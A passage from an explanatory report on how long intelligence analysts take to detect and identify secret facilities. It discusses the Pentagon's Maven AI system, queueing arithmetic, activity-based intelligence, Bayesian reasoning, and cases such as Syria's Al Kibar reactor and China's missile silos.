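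On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven Smart System become a programme of record, an approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. The change was due by the end of September, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. The order also gave the Pentagon's AI office 30 days to take over supervision of the system from NGA and put the Army in charge of future contracts with Palantir.

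Use of the platform has since grown quickly. A Pentagon official said in September that more than 100,000 personnel used it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), up from about 20,000 in May 2025. A new licence opened the system to every Marine Corps command from 1 October; the previous one had covered only some of them (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

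### What the software does with an image

When a new image arrives, a computer-vision model searches it for kinds of object it has learned from labelled examples, such as aircraft and tanks. It marks each one with a box, a label and a position. The software can also compare these positions with earlier ones. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, it can detect a buildup of equipment that may indicate a new or newly active base.

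Maven Smart System then places the detections on a map. It outlines possible targets in yellow. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and places that troops must not attack, such as schools and hospitals. In 2024, the US command for the Middle East used a version that drew on 179 data sources. An analyst can open a detection, compare it with radar or intercepted signals from the same place, and accept or reject the label. For a strike, the platform also suggests aircraft or missiles and sends the request to the people who must approve it.

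People therefore decide whether a label is right and what to do about it, but the software has a large influence on which images they examine. If the model finds nothing in an image, an analyst may never open it. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, said in June 2026 that an analyst first runs computer vision on the images, which helps to show which ones are worth looking at, and then works out what they mean (MeriTalk, *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*). NGA turns the analyst's observations into data and feeds them back into its AI.

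NGA also wants some reports to go out without an analyst. In September 2025 its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that Maven would begin sending commanders entirely machine-generated intelligence by June 2026. This is consistent with Baker's description, since an agency can automate routine counts that need little interpretation, such as the number of bombers at a known airfield, and still have people study unusual sites. A machine-generated report on the invented site could go out on day 32 with the number of lorries and the size of the foundations, but detection time would end then only if the report also included what was being built.

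### How accurate the software is

The best-known accuracy figures come from tests with the 18th Airborne Corps in 2024 or earlier. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, gives Maven's success rate as about 60% and the human analysts' as 84%. Both percentages measure how often an object was identified correctly, not how often the analysts or the software reported a target that was not there.

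A 60% success rate is less of a handicap for a construction site than for a tank, because the site stays where it is. If errors were independent from one image to the next, the software's chance of identifying an object in at least one of two images would be

1 − 0.4² = 84%

which is as good as a human analyst with one image. With three images, it would reach about 94%.

But Maven's errors are unlikely to be independent, because its training images showed mostly deserts and its success rate dropped in other surroundings.

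The developers have since had time to improve the software. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) describes how they worked with the corps in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback. When soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate, the developers quickly improved it. Soldiers can notice such a drop if they already know where the targets are, but the defenders have no list of hidden construction sites to check the algorithm against.

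NGA now claims that Maven has helped commands by improving its models until they match or exceed human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but it gives no figures for this on its website. The agency has also started a pilot programme to accredit computer-vision models, which could provide more useful evidence if the agency published the results.

### How much faster it makes people

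Estimates of how much Maven speeds up work range from less than threefold to a hundredfold, partly because they measure different things. At the low end, a senior targeting officer estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. CSIS cites a much larger estimate from Manson's book, in which an unnamed NGA official says computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it five times faster again.

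The hundredfold figure is the difference in staff size. According to Probasco, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. Her study relies mainly on interviews, along with a visit to one development exercise, and nobody tested the two cells side by side. They worked about twenty years apart, so better satellites and networks probably explain some of the improvement. Whitworth repeated the comparison in 2025 and added that the smaller team had outperformed the older cell.

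He also said that in a recent exercise one unit had cut the time between sensing a target and attacking it from hours to minutes. The often-cited figure of 1,000 decisions an hour is only a goal of the Army's leaders.

Nearly all these figures come from people who run or use the software, and outsiders have few ways to check them. Kraus notes that Maven's budget is classified and that the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years.

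The claim about hours and minutes matters least for the invented site. In the Army's first live-fire exercise with Maven in 2020, the targeting process took 743 minutes. Cutting a process of that length to almost nothing would save the defenders half a day, but the site's image waits 31 days before anyone starts examining it. The number of images the office can examine per day therefore matters far more than how quickly it can examine an urgent one.

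The table shows how the wait for the site's image depends on that number, assuming the analysts still review the 60 ports and airfields first.

| Images the analysts can examine per day | Construction images waiting on day 32 | Wait | First look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,240 | 31 days | day 63 |
| 110 | 620 | 12 days | day 44 |
| 125 | about 20 | under a day | by day 33 |
| 1,000 | almost none | minutes | day 32 |

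Once the analysts can examine more images than arrive, the backlog stops growing. A short queue still forms on busy days. If images arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives

mean time from arrival to finished look = 1 / (images they can examine per day − images arriving per day)

With 125 and 120, this comes to a fifth of a day for all images together and about twice that for the construction images, because they come second.

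Software that raised the office's capacity from 100 images a day to 125 would therefore bring the first look forward by about 30 days. A further eightfold increase would save less than one more day. Even the lowest estimate of Maven's effect, from 30 decisions an hour to 80, is a larger increase than the defenders need.

The improvement might not require better object recognition. Cukor said in March 2026 that before such software existed, people spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If that rough estimate is right, the defenders could go from 100 images a day to 125 by cutting the time spent collecting data by about a fifth. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that Maven Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, which would save time on collecting data even if its computer vision were poor.

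Greater speed would help if a backlog already existed. If the defenders installed the software only on day 32, the site's image would have 1,240 older ones ahead of it. An office that could examine 125 images a day would take 19 days to reach it, while one that could examine 1,000 a day would take less than two.

The defenders would also need more speed if the number of images tripled. They would then receive 180 images of ports and airfields and 180 of construction every day. If Maven raised their capacity to about 270 images a day, in line with the targeting officer's estimate, they could examine only 90 of the construction images each day. After 62 days, the wait for construction images would be 62 days, twice as long as it was before they had the software.

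### Known targets and unknown sites

The US military used Maven heavily in its 2026 war with Iran. CSIS says the system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. According to Terrill, officials claim they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 separate targets in the first 96 hours, an average of one every three minutes.

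These numbers measure how fast a military can attack, not how fast it can discover something new. Many of the targets hit on the first day were probably fixed sites that American planners had listed before the war. In Ukraine, too, the troops using Maven already had a war zone to search and knew many of the kinds of equipment to look for. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, point out that key details remain hidden from the public, including how well the AI performs in battle.

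The defenders have neither advantage at the invented site. A model trained to recognise tanks and missile launchers can count the lorries outside a half-built chemical plant, but on day 33 the analyst could not tell from one count that this site is the important one.

NGA's ASPEN programme, a five-year effort to modernise its analysis that began in May 2023, is meant both to monitor known places and to support "searching for unknown behaviors at unknown locations". The second purpose is very close to the defenders' problem, but it is an aim rather than a result. The agency's commercial chief said in May 2026 that 85% to 90% of the Luno contracts for commercial analysis awarded so far used some form of AI, according to Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says*. This shows that contractors have adopted the technology, but it does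 not measure how soon they find new construction.

The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven Smart System and a related system in its 2027 budget, citing the need to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces. Faster access to data can still help analysts looking for new factories, but the developers may base their next improvements on other needs.

### When the faster queue fails

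The software itself can fall behind. Suppose 1,000 raw images arrive each day and the computers can process 950. After 62 days, 3,100 images are waiting for the software, and a new one waits more than three days before it enters the analysts' queue. An office that measured only the analysts' queue would miss this delay. Albon (2025), in *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025*, lists more money for AI computing among NGA's priorities, which suggests that the agency did not have as much as it wanted. More computers can fix the problem if the budget allows.

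Losing a supplier can also interrupt the work, as happened when Google and its successor left. Anthropic had provided Maven Smart System's language model, but in 2026 the Pentagon ordered its contractors to stop using the company's models after a dispute about restrictions on their use.

The software could also discard the image that matters. If it saves analysts time by hiding images in which it finds nothing, and it recognises the invented site only 60% of the time, there is a 40% chance that nobody sees the first sharp image. In the dry season the next cue comes about ten days later, and the next sharp image two days after that. If the software has an independent 60% chance of recognising the site in each image, these misses add eight days on average and reduce the saving from 30 days to 22. The delay would be far longer if the software repeated the same mistake every time.

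Analysts can also trust the software too much. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If a team of 20 made 1,000 decisions an hour, with each person working alone, they would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough to confirm a tank. At the invented site, an analyst in a hurry might accept the label "warehouse" on day 33 and close the case, when a longer look would have led them to ask why a warehouse needs such deep foundations. The office would then have been better off with a careful look on day 63.

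The defenders can check for this by mixing in test images whose answers they already know. If one label in ten is wrong and the analysts reject only one in a hundred, they are letting at least nine out of ten errors through. Users can also trust the system too little. The troops in Somalia who disconnected the first version got no benefit from it, and in 2025 NGA still listed building its staff's trust in AI as a priority.

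Even when the software and the analysts both do well, the queue may move to another stage of the work. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's account that language models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and that people were gradually losing the ability to check the results. At that rate, a new target needs checking every 17 seconds, day and night. Some work also moves earlier, because people have to label the images that train the models. NGA has planned to spend more than $700 million on labelling.

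The same thing can happen in the invented country. Suppose one image in ten needs further research, and a second team can research ten cases a day. That team could just keep up when the analysts examined 100 images a day, but the analysts now examine all 120 and pass on 12 cases. After 62 days, 124 cases are waiting, so the invented site waits another 12 days for research. The defenders could recover those 12 days by moving a few analysts from first looks to research, if they notice that the queue has moved to the second team.

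## Combining sources to find unknown activity

On day 33 an analyst notices deep foundations in the sharp image of the invented site. If the defenders have moved enough people to research, work on the case can start that day. The next delay is in linking the image to other evidence, some of which may have been in another office's files for weeks.

### From known targets to unknown ones

Cold War analysts usually knew which airfield or missile silo mattered and what preparations there would look like, so they ordered pictures of it and watched for those signs.

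Activity-based intelligence is meant for cases where analysts know neither where to look nor what signs to look for. Patrick Biltgen and Stephen Ryan wrote the first public textbook on it, *Activity-Based Intelligence*. A set of online notes, *Lecture on The Challenge of Counterintelligence Cultures* (2020), reproduces long extracts from the book. Biltgen and Ryan divide analysts' work into four kinds.

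| | Known place | Unknown place |
|---|---|---|
| **Known signs** | Monitoring | Search |
| **Unknown signs** | Research | Discovery |

Looking for missile sites along China's coast was a search, because the researchers knew what a finished site looked like. Finding the invented site is closer to discovery, because the defenders have only a rough idea of what a half-built dangerous plant would look like.

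The method came out of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where insurgents looked like everyone around them. David Gauthier, who led NGA's work on it, described its history in *A Better Toolbox*, a 2012 Trajectory article. Between about 2004 and 2006, analysts sent to the two countries put data from several intelligence disciplines into one large database, because all the records had only location in common. When a house appeared in a new report, they could look up everything else recorded at that location and use it to find the next house in the network.

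### The four working rules

The method's first rule is to tie every record to a place and a time. Many records have no coordinates, but an analyst can often work them out. Biltgen and Ryan give the example of a poem that names no place, which an analyst can map to the house where the poet was living. An analyst could tie an invoice for industrial pumps to the supplier's factory and the date of issue.

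Analysts also keep records before they know what they will use them for. Gauthier compared this to a police fingerprint database, and suggested storing the licence plate of every vehicle in Baghdad even though most would never matter. The textbook's case studies include Malaysia Airlines flight 370, which disappeared in 2014. Searchers first concentrated on the sea near its last known position. But a ground station had automatically logged a communications satellite's routine signals, and engineers later used those logs to work out that the plane had flown on for hours, which moved the search to the southern Indian Ocean.

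The third rule is to give every source the same chance to prove useful, whether it is a social media post or a secret intercept. Analysts still have to account for each source's reliability, as Atwood (2015) points out in *Activity Based Intelligence Revolutionizing Military Intelligence Analysis*.

The last rule, integrating the data before analysing it, changes the timetable most. In the older process, imagery specialists and signals specialists each work through their own material and pass on what looks important by itself. If three offices each hold one weak sign, nobody may ever see the three together. Atwood uses the example of the chemical attack in Syria on 21 August 2013. The White House said afterwards that American agencies had collected signs of the preparations during the previous three days. Atwood imagines an imagery analyst who dismisses routine-looking movement at a site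 but would have looked harder after hearing of an intercepted order. This is a plausible account of how a warning gets lost, but Atwood presents it as hypothetical and has no evidence that integrating the data earlier would have produced a warning.

Gauthier's own list in 2012 included a different rule, that analysts should write down the 20 things they look at and dismiss as well as the one they report. If an analyst calls the invented site a warehouse but records its deep foundations, a later search can still find that detail.

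### How software joins records

Software first places the records on one grid of places and times, along with the possible error in each. A satellite image may be accurate to a few metres, while an intercepted radio call might come from anywhere within five kilometres of its estimated position. A circle of that radius covers about 79 km² and would contain one or two construction sites on average in the invented country, but about twelve in a district as busy as the one near Dubai.

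The software then has to decide whether two records concern the same thing. For a record that lies close to a site, one simple test is

match ratio = e^(−d²/2σ²) / (2πσ²λ)

where d is the distance between them in kilometres, σ is the typical error in the record's position and λ is the number of unrelated records of that kind per square kilometre. The ratio compares how often a record that belongs to the site would appear at that distance with how often an unrelated one would.

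Suppose an electricity company's order for a heavy power connection is recorded half a kilometre from the invented site, with a typical location error of one kilometre. If there is one such order for every 500 km², the likelihood ratio is about 70, which is good evidence of a match. If there is one for every 5 km², the ratio is 0.7, and the order is slightly more likely to be there by chance. Analysts can then compare other details, such as the customer's name, to reject matches that rest on location alone.

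Next, the software joins the matched records into tracks and networks. A lorry photographed at a quarry in the morning may be the one outside the site at noon, or another of the same model. Tracking software can keep several possible routes open until a later sighting rules some out. However, longer chains of links are less likely to be entirely correct. If each of four links has an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole chain has only a 66% chance.

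The final step is to score the result, which Bayes' rule does by multiplying likelihood ratios, as it did for repeated images of one site. The textbook also covers Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets analysts leave part of their belief uncommitted when they don't know enough to divide it among the possible explanations.

### Three weak signs at the invented site

The defenders find unusually deep earthmoving, a new high-capacity power line and heavy lorry traffic at the site. Each of these signs would appear at 80% of dangerous plants and at a smaller share of ordinary construction sites.

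| Sign | Dangerous plants | Ordinary sites | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep earthmoving | 80% | 8% | 10 |
| New power line | 80% | 4% | 20 |
| Heavy lorry traffic | 80% | 16% | 5 |

No single sign is strong evidence. The odds that a given site is the dangerous plant start at 1 to 20,000, and even the power line improves them only to 1 to 1,000. If the signs are independent, the combined ratio is 10 × 20 × 5 = 1,000, which raises the odds to 1 to 20, or a chance of nearly 5%. The defenders would expect only about ten ordinary sites nationwide to show all three signs, few enough to investigate one by one.

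But the signs are probably not independent, because any large factory needs deep foundations, a lot of electricity and many deliveries. Suppose that 4% of the ordinary sites, or 800, are large factories, and that each of these shows each sign 80% of the time, just like the dangerous plant. The percentages in the table can all stay the same, with the smaller sites making up the rest. The chance that an ordinary site shows all three signs is now

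0.04 × 0.8³ + a negligible share from smaller sites ≈ 2.05%

About 410 ordinary sites would therefore show all three, not ten. A dangerous plant shows all three 51.2% of the time and an ordinary site 2.05% of the time, so the true combined ratio is about 25. The odds that a site showing all three is dangerous are 1 to 800, and analysts who assumed independence would have overstated them by a factor of 40.

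The power line alone multiplied the odds by 20. Adding the other two signs raised this only to 25, because all three are mainly evidence that the site is a large factory. The defenders would gain more from a sign that distinguishes dangerous plants from other large factories. If 80% of dangerous plants had no identifiable owner, compared with 2% of other large factories, finding that the site had none would bring the odds back to about 1 to 20. AI could help by estimating from past construction projects which signs usually occur together, so that the software doesn't count the same fact three times.

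### Searching a graph of objects and changes

Another way to combine signs is to describe the whole pattern and have software search for it. Researchers led by Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, built such a search engine, which Brost, Carroll and colleagues describe in *Geospatial-Temporal Semantic Graphs for Automated Wide-Area Search*. The software divides images into areas such as buildings, roads, water, grass and bare earth. Each area becomes a point in a graph, stored with its size, shape, height and dates. Links between points record which areas are close together and which replaced others, as when grass became bare earth and then a building.

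An analyst searches the graph with a template. For power stations, the template required a large building at least 25 metres high and gave credit for chimneys, coal piles, transformers and water nearby. The software scores how well each required part fits, from 0 to 1, and combines the n scores as

match score = n / (1/q₁ + 1/q₂ + … + 1/qₙ)

This penalises a bad fit more than an ordinary average does. If two parts fit perfectly and a third scores 0.25, the match scores 0.5 instead of 0.75.

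Brost (2018), in *Geospatial-Temporal Semantic Graphs for Wide-Area Search*, reports tests on 2,289 km² of three American areas and Mumbai.

| Search | Correct matches | False matches | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil-fuel power stations | 16 | 60 | 21% |
| Groups of storage tanks | 76 | 29 | 72% |
| Groups of tanks near water | 30 | 4 | 88% |
| Refineries | 4 | 0 | 100% |

The ranking was better than one might expect from the 21%, because the ten best matches for power stations were all correct. The wrong matches further down the list included a shipyard, a stadium and skyscrapers near water. The searches worked best for large, lasting objects with several visible parts and few lookalikes. Objects at ground level were harder to find than buildings, and templates couldn't use property boundaries or features inside buildings, because these don't show in images. The software sometimes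 found "buildings" where people had cut down trees, because the height data was older than the photograph.

A half-built plant would be hard to find with this method, because on day 33 it has few parts to match and the defenders may not know which parts to search for. Brost demonstrated a search for groups of at least five new buildings by comparing images from 2006 and 2011, but gave no accuracy figures and called the analysis of time "an open frontier". The method also depends on good height maps. The best maps in the tests came from aircraft carrying laser scanners, which the defenders could not fly over a hostile country. Maps made from satellite images blurred neighbouring tanks together.

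### How much time joining records saves

At the invented site, the builder puts up the power line on day 40 and a satellite photographs it on day 45. Three separate offices hold the records of earthmoving, lorries and power lines, and each takes ten days to answer a request. If an analyst starts on day 33 and asks one office at a time, leaving the power line until last, the final answer arrives on day 63. If the analyst asks all three on day 33, the answers arrive by day 43, before the satellite has photographed the line, so somebody has to think of asking again. With a shared database and a standing alert, software can link the line to the site on day 45.

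The database would save 18 days compared with asking the offices in turn. Even the best software could not shorten the 12 days from day 33 to day 45, because the third sign would not yet be in any record.

There is little public evidence of such time savings in the search for new construction. Letitia Long, then NGA's director, predicted that activity-based intelligence would find "unknown unknowns" more quickly than ever before, according to Nextgov's *NGA* (2014). Atwood writes that detecting a pattern should take minutes instead of days, and suggests that analysts could concentrate on the relevant 20% of the data instead of working through 80% of it. Those are goals for a system that the Pentagon had not yet built.

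The best evidence that combining sources helps comes from analysts' experience of gathering data. According to CSIS, before Maven Smart System, analysts sometimes had to consult printouts from terminals in different places. Putting everything on one map must save some time, but this evidence comes from targeting rather than from finding unknown activity.

Brost timed one complete search for tanks near water. After the computers had spent about 12 hours preparing the graph, designing the template took 15 minutes, running it took 3, and reviewing the results took 30. At that rate, one machine would need 221 days to prepare the graph for the invented country, and a hundred machines would need just over two days. Brost did not time people doing the same search without the software, and most of the facilities had stood for years. To measure how much sooner the software reveals a site, researchers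 could replay old records of known sites to two teams, as they could with change-detection software, and give only one team the joined database.

### Coincidences, factories and the law

The most serious objection to searching without a hypothesis is that it will turn up coincidences. The textbook's foreword concedes that analysts will find "lots of spurious correlations". With 100 kinds of record, there are 4,950 possible pairs. If each pair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of lining up by accident at a site, the country's 20,001 sites will produce about 99,000 coincidences. Biltgen and Ryan argue that more data makes the method more powerful because correlations become more likely. But accidental correlations become more likely too, and doubling the kinds of record would roughly quadruple them.

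Defenders of combining sources say a correlation is only a hint about where to look next. They can also state in advance what a pattern predicts and check that prediction against the following month's records. If coincidences recurred independently each month, about 99 of the 99,000 would pass the check. However, the check would delay a warning by a month and would not remove coincidences with a lasting cause, such as a quarry whose lorries pass the site every day.

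A method made for finding insurgents may also work poorly for finding factories. Biltgen and Ryan write that activities are "not about places or equipment or objects", and that the method was designed for human networks. They also explain that the older approach worked against the Soviet Union because Soviet activities were large and slow enough for occasional satellite passes to record. A 300-day construction project is more like those activities than like a bomb-maker moving between houses. In Iraq, an explosion gave analysts a place and time from which to trace people backwards, but they have no such starting point for a secret factory until something draws attention to it.

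Supporters can reply that people build factories, and that drivers, suppliers and engineers leave records elsewhere. Biltgen and Ryan say that the same techniques work against states, and the day 30 cue could take the place of the explosion. Analysts could then trace the lorries back to a supplier and find out what else it delivers. This seems a good use of the method, but it begins with a site that change detection has already found. Discovering the site from the lorries alone would be much harder.

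Collecting everything in case it proves useful also runs into legal limits. Biltgen and Ryan discuss Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI seek business records for terrorism investigations. The US government used it to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise this, and Congress ended the bulk collection later that year.

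Such limits matter less for the three signs at the invented site, because images of foreign earthworks, power lines and lorries contain little personal information. They would matter much more if the builder were a company in the defenders' own country. Records of payments, phone calls and staff movements could best distinguish its plant from 800 other factories, but the law is also most likely to protect those records.

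## Working out what a facility is for

By day 45 the defenders have linked deep earthmoving, heavy lorry traffic and a new power line to the invented site. They know somebody is building a large factory there, but about 410 ordinary sites in the country show the same three signs. Judging the site's purpose is the seventh of the eight delays, and it can be the longest because the evidence that would settle the question may be hidden under a roof.

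### What shows from outside

Satellite images best show what a building exchanges with its surroundings. A power plant needs lines to carry electricity away, and a plant that uses a lot of electricity needs transformers, which analysts can count. Nearly all the electricity a building uses turns into heat, so analysts can roughly estimate its power use from its fans, cooling towers and water pumps. Railway sidings and roads with wide bends suggest heavy loads. Earth banks between small, widely spaced buildings suggest explosives. Double fences and guard posts show that the owner fears intruders, but prisons and gold refineries have them too.

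Images of a facility's exterior don't show which process runs inside, how pure the product is or what the owner will do with it. A centrifuge hall that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and the building looks the same either way.

### Al Kibar

Syria secretly built a nuclear reactor at Al Kibar, in the desert near the Euphrates. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008) uses satellite images to date the start of work to between 26 April and 4 August 2001. A commercial satellite photographed the site on 13 September 2003. In Fox News' *New Photo Shows Suspected Syrian Nuclear Facility*, David Albright, who heads a Washington institute that studies nuclear programmes, guessed that US officials had come across the building but had not known it was a reactor.

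The officials themselves gave a later date in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). By 2003 they judged that contacts between North Koreans and senior Syrians were probably about something nuclear, but they did not know where the work was. In 2005 they learned of a joint project somewhere in the region, searched images of the area and found a large building whose exterior was already complete. It had no visible power supply, ventilation or cooling system of the kind they expected at a reactor.

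In spring 2007 American intelligence acquired dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some from inside the building during construction. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts to satellite images to confirm that the photographs showed the same building. One photograph showed the top of the reactor vessel, with openings for fuel and control rods arranged like those of North Korea's Yongbyon reactor. Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007, about a month after the builders finished the last work visible from outside.

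If work started in June 2001 and the photographs arrived in April 2007, the Americans took about 70 months to identify a project that took about 74 months to build. Finding the building took four or five years, and working out what it was took another one or two.

Modern change detection could have shortened the first of these delays by years. It might also have shortened the second, because the only high-quality images the Americans had from before the search already showed a finished shell. Albright and Brannan (2007), in *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*, write that a sharp satellite image would have revealed an exposed reactor vessel. But they add that North Korea builds its vessels gradually in place instead of lowering in finished parts with a large crane, so the roof can go on early. Defenders who found such a site in its first months might have had only a short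 time to see inside before it was covered.

### Comparing rival explanations

Analysts can make nearly any building fit a suspicion if they look only for evidence that supports it. A better method is to list several possible purposes, work out what they would expect to see for each, and look for evidence that distinguishes between them. The American officials did this at Al Kibar, and the IAEA later tested Syria's own explanations. Their arguments were as follows.

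| Explanation | What it predicts | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Oil-fired power station | fuel tanks, turbines, power lines leading out | none of these |
| Pumps for a water treatment plant | a pipe from the pumps to the plant | no such pipe until after the bombing |
| Missile building | suitable hatches, little need for water | unsuitable openings, and enough pumping to remove 25 MW of heat |
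| Reactor for making plutonium | cooling water, a return pipe to the river, thick shielding, no power lines leading out | all of these |

The size of the building fits several of the explanations, so it is weak evidence for any one of them. The return pipe is much stronger evidence, because water going to a treatment plant would not need to flow back to the river.

Some of this evidence was not visible in early satellite images. The shielding appeared only after the bombs had opened the building. Albright and Brannan identified the site as a possible reactor from an image taken on 10 August 2007, partly because it showed a pump station on the river. An older image on Google Earth did not show the pump station, and they wrote that without it the site's purpose would have been very difficult to interpret. Even with the pump station visible, the nonproliferation expert Joseph Cirincione and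 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, were sceptical that the building was a reactor, according to NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*.

Missing evidence can mislead too. In Arms Control Wonk (2008), a blog on nuclear weapons, an analyst admitted he had been wrong to argue that a reactor without a chimney could not be close to completion. After he made that argument, American experts concluded that the builders had hidden the ventilation, with air intakes along one wall. If 95% of nearly finished reactors had a visible chimney, and no ordinary building of this shape did, the absence of one would cut the odds of a reactor to a twentieth of what they were. If half of all secret reactors hid their chimneys, it would only halve the odds.

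In November 2008 the IAEA still could not rule out a non-nuclear use for the Syrian building. It concluded in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) that the building was "very likely" a reactor. It had visited the site once, after Syria had demolished the building and cleared the debris, and had found processed uranium particles there.

Analysts can also know what a facility does without knowing what it is for. The American officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. They believed it was, because they could see no other use for the plutonium, but they had not found the other parts of such a programme. A reporter objected that the reactor made no sense without a plant to extract the plutonium.

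Inspectors found some of the missing parts in 2026, after a new Syrian government let them in. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe* reports that they found 73 tons of uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, and visited a site planned for reprocessing, the step that extracts plutonium. The IAEA now says the building was a reactor. But Murphy (2026), in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*, reports that the agency's current director, Rafael Grossi, said the former government's intentions "cannot be judged", so defenders who waited for certainty about intentions would still not have it after 25 years.

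### Silos or wind turbines

Analysts needed far less time to identify China's new missile silos, because they already knew what such silos looked like. At the end of June 2021, Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth of the Middlebury Institute in California used commercial satellite images to report about 120 silos under construction near Yumen, in the north-western province of Gansu. In July, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported a second field near Hami, in Xinjiang, and in August other researchers described a third in Inner Mongolia.

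Older images showed that construction had begun at Yumen in about March 2020 and at Hami about a year later. The public learned of Yumen after roughly 15 months and of Hami after less than five. The US government may have known sooner. After the second discovery, US Strategic Command said the public was finding out what the command had been saying all along.

Some Chinese media and internet users replied that the site at Yumen was a wind farm. This was reasonable to consider, because Gansu has many wind farms, and turbines also stand in regular patterns on concrete foundations. But the holes at Yumen were about three kilometres apart, and turbines are normally well under a kilometre apart. The holes also had large inflatable shelters over them, like those analysts had seen over silos at a Chinese missile training area. The site had cable trenches and what looked like underground control centres.

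Suppose that, before anyone looked closely, a wind farm was 100 times as likely as a silo field. If half of silo fields had this spacing and these shelters, but only one wind farm in 1,000 did, the likelihood ratio would be 500, and the odds would become 5 to 1 in favour of silos. These figures are invented, but they show why the many real wind farms in Gansu did not settle whether this site was one.

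Later images could also help distinguish between the two explanations. A wind farm should have had towers within months. By early 2022, workers had removed the shelters at Yumen, and no turbines had appeared. The Pentagon had already described at least three silo fields in its November 2021 annual report on China.

Satellite images could not show how many missiles China would put in the silos, because an empty silo and a loaded one look the same once the lid is closed. Lewis suggested that China might move a small number of missiles among many silos, so that an enemy would have to attack every silo.

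### Measuring a data centre by its cooling

Analysts use similar reasoning to estimate how much power AI data centres use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, combines satellite images with building permits and company statements. Large AI data centres produce so much heat that much of their cooling equipment stands outdoors or on the roof. Epoch's researchers identify the type of equipment, count the units and measure the fans. They use this information to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and hence how much power the computers can use.

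Suppose a building has 60 cooling units with 20 fans each, and each fan can remove 75 kW of heat. Together they can remove 90 MW. Epoch warns that the true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice its estimate, depending on how fast the fans run, so the range would be 45 to 180 MW. Transformers, substations and generator permits can help narrow the range.

The same equipment gives clues about function. Like an AI data centre, a cryptocurrency mine uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat, but its owner can let it shut down during a power cut. Rows of backup generators therefore suggest a data centre with customers who expect it to stay on. Some AI developers accept interruptions too, so a lack of generators is only weak evidence of a mine. Images of the cooling equipment don't show which chips are inside, or whether they are used to train a new model or to answer questions from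 the public.

Epoch also has an advantage over the defenders because companies usually announce their data centres. At Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI now has one of its largest sites, the developer Crusoe started building in June 2024 and announced an AI data centre the next month. Epoch used the images to measure the site and follow its progress, but didn't need them to work out its purpose.

The dates below for Al Kibar come from the US government, while those for the silos and the data centre are when the public learned of them.

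| Site | Work visible | Site noticed | Purpose judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Kibar reactor | mid-2001 | 2005 or 2006 | spring 2007 |
| Yumen silo field | March 2020 | by June 2021 | June 2021 |
| Hami silo field | March 2021 | by July 2021 | July 2021 |
| Abilene data centre | June 2024 | July 2024 | July 2024 |

### When more images don't help

Suppose the defenders find that the invented site has no identifiable owner, which brings the odds that it is the dangerous plant to about 1 to 20. The remaining innocent explanation is a refrigerated warehouse, which would account for all three signs. Tall automated racks need deep foundations, refrigeration needs a strong power supply, and food arrives by lorry.

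The defenders order ten more sharp images. Each shows a large building with lorries outside and fans along one wall. If 70% of images of either kind of site would look like this, the likelihood ratio of each image is 0.7 / 0.7, or 1, and

new odds = 1/20 × 1¹⁰ = 1/20

The ten images leave the chance that the site is dangerous at just under 5%, and a thousand more like them would not change it. Software that analyses the images in a second instead of a week therefore does not help the defenders work out whether the site is dangerous.

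Software could make matters worse by treating such images as weak evidence. If it wrongly assigned each one a ratio of 1.3, ten images would multiply the odds by about 14 and raise the apparent chance of a dangerous plant to 41%. The defenders might then act on this increase, which came entirely from the error.

A single image of distinctive equipment would be much stronger evidence. For example, the builder might leave a corrosion-resistant steel vessel in the yard for a day. If a satellite would photograph such a vessel at 30% of dangerous plants and 0.3% of refrigerated warehouses, seeing one multiplies the odds that the site is dangerous by 100, from 1:20 to 5:1.

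### What classifiers can do

Researchers have trained software to label buildings by function. One of the main datasets, Functional Map of the World (2018, cited in Goldberg et al.), is meant for predicting how buildings and land are used from series of high-resolution images. It has about a million images in 62 categories, such as hospitals, prisons and airports. Networks trained on it label roughly four in five images correctly.

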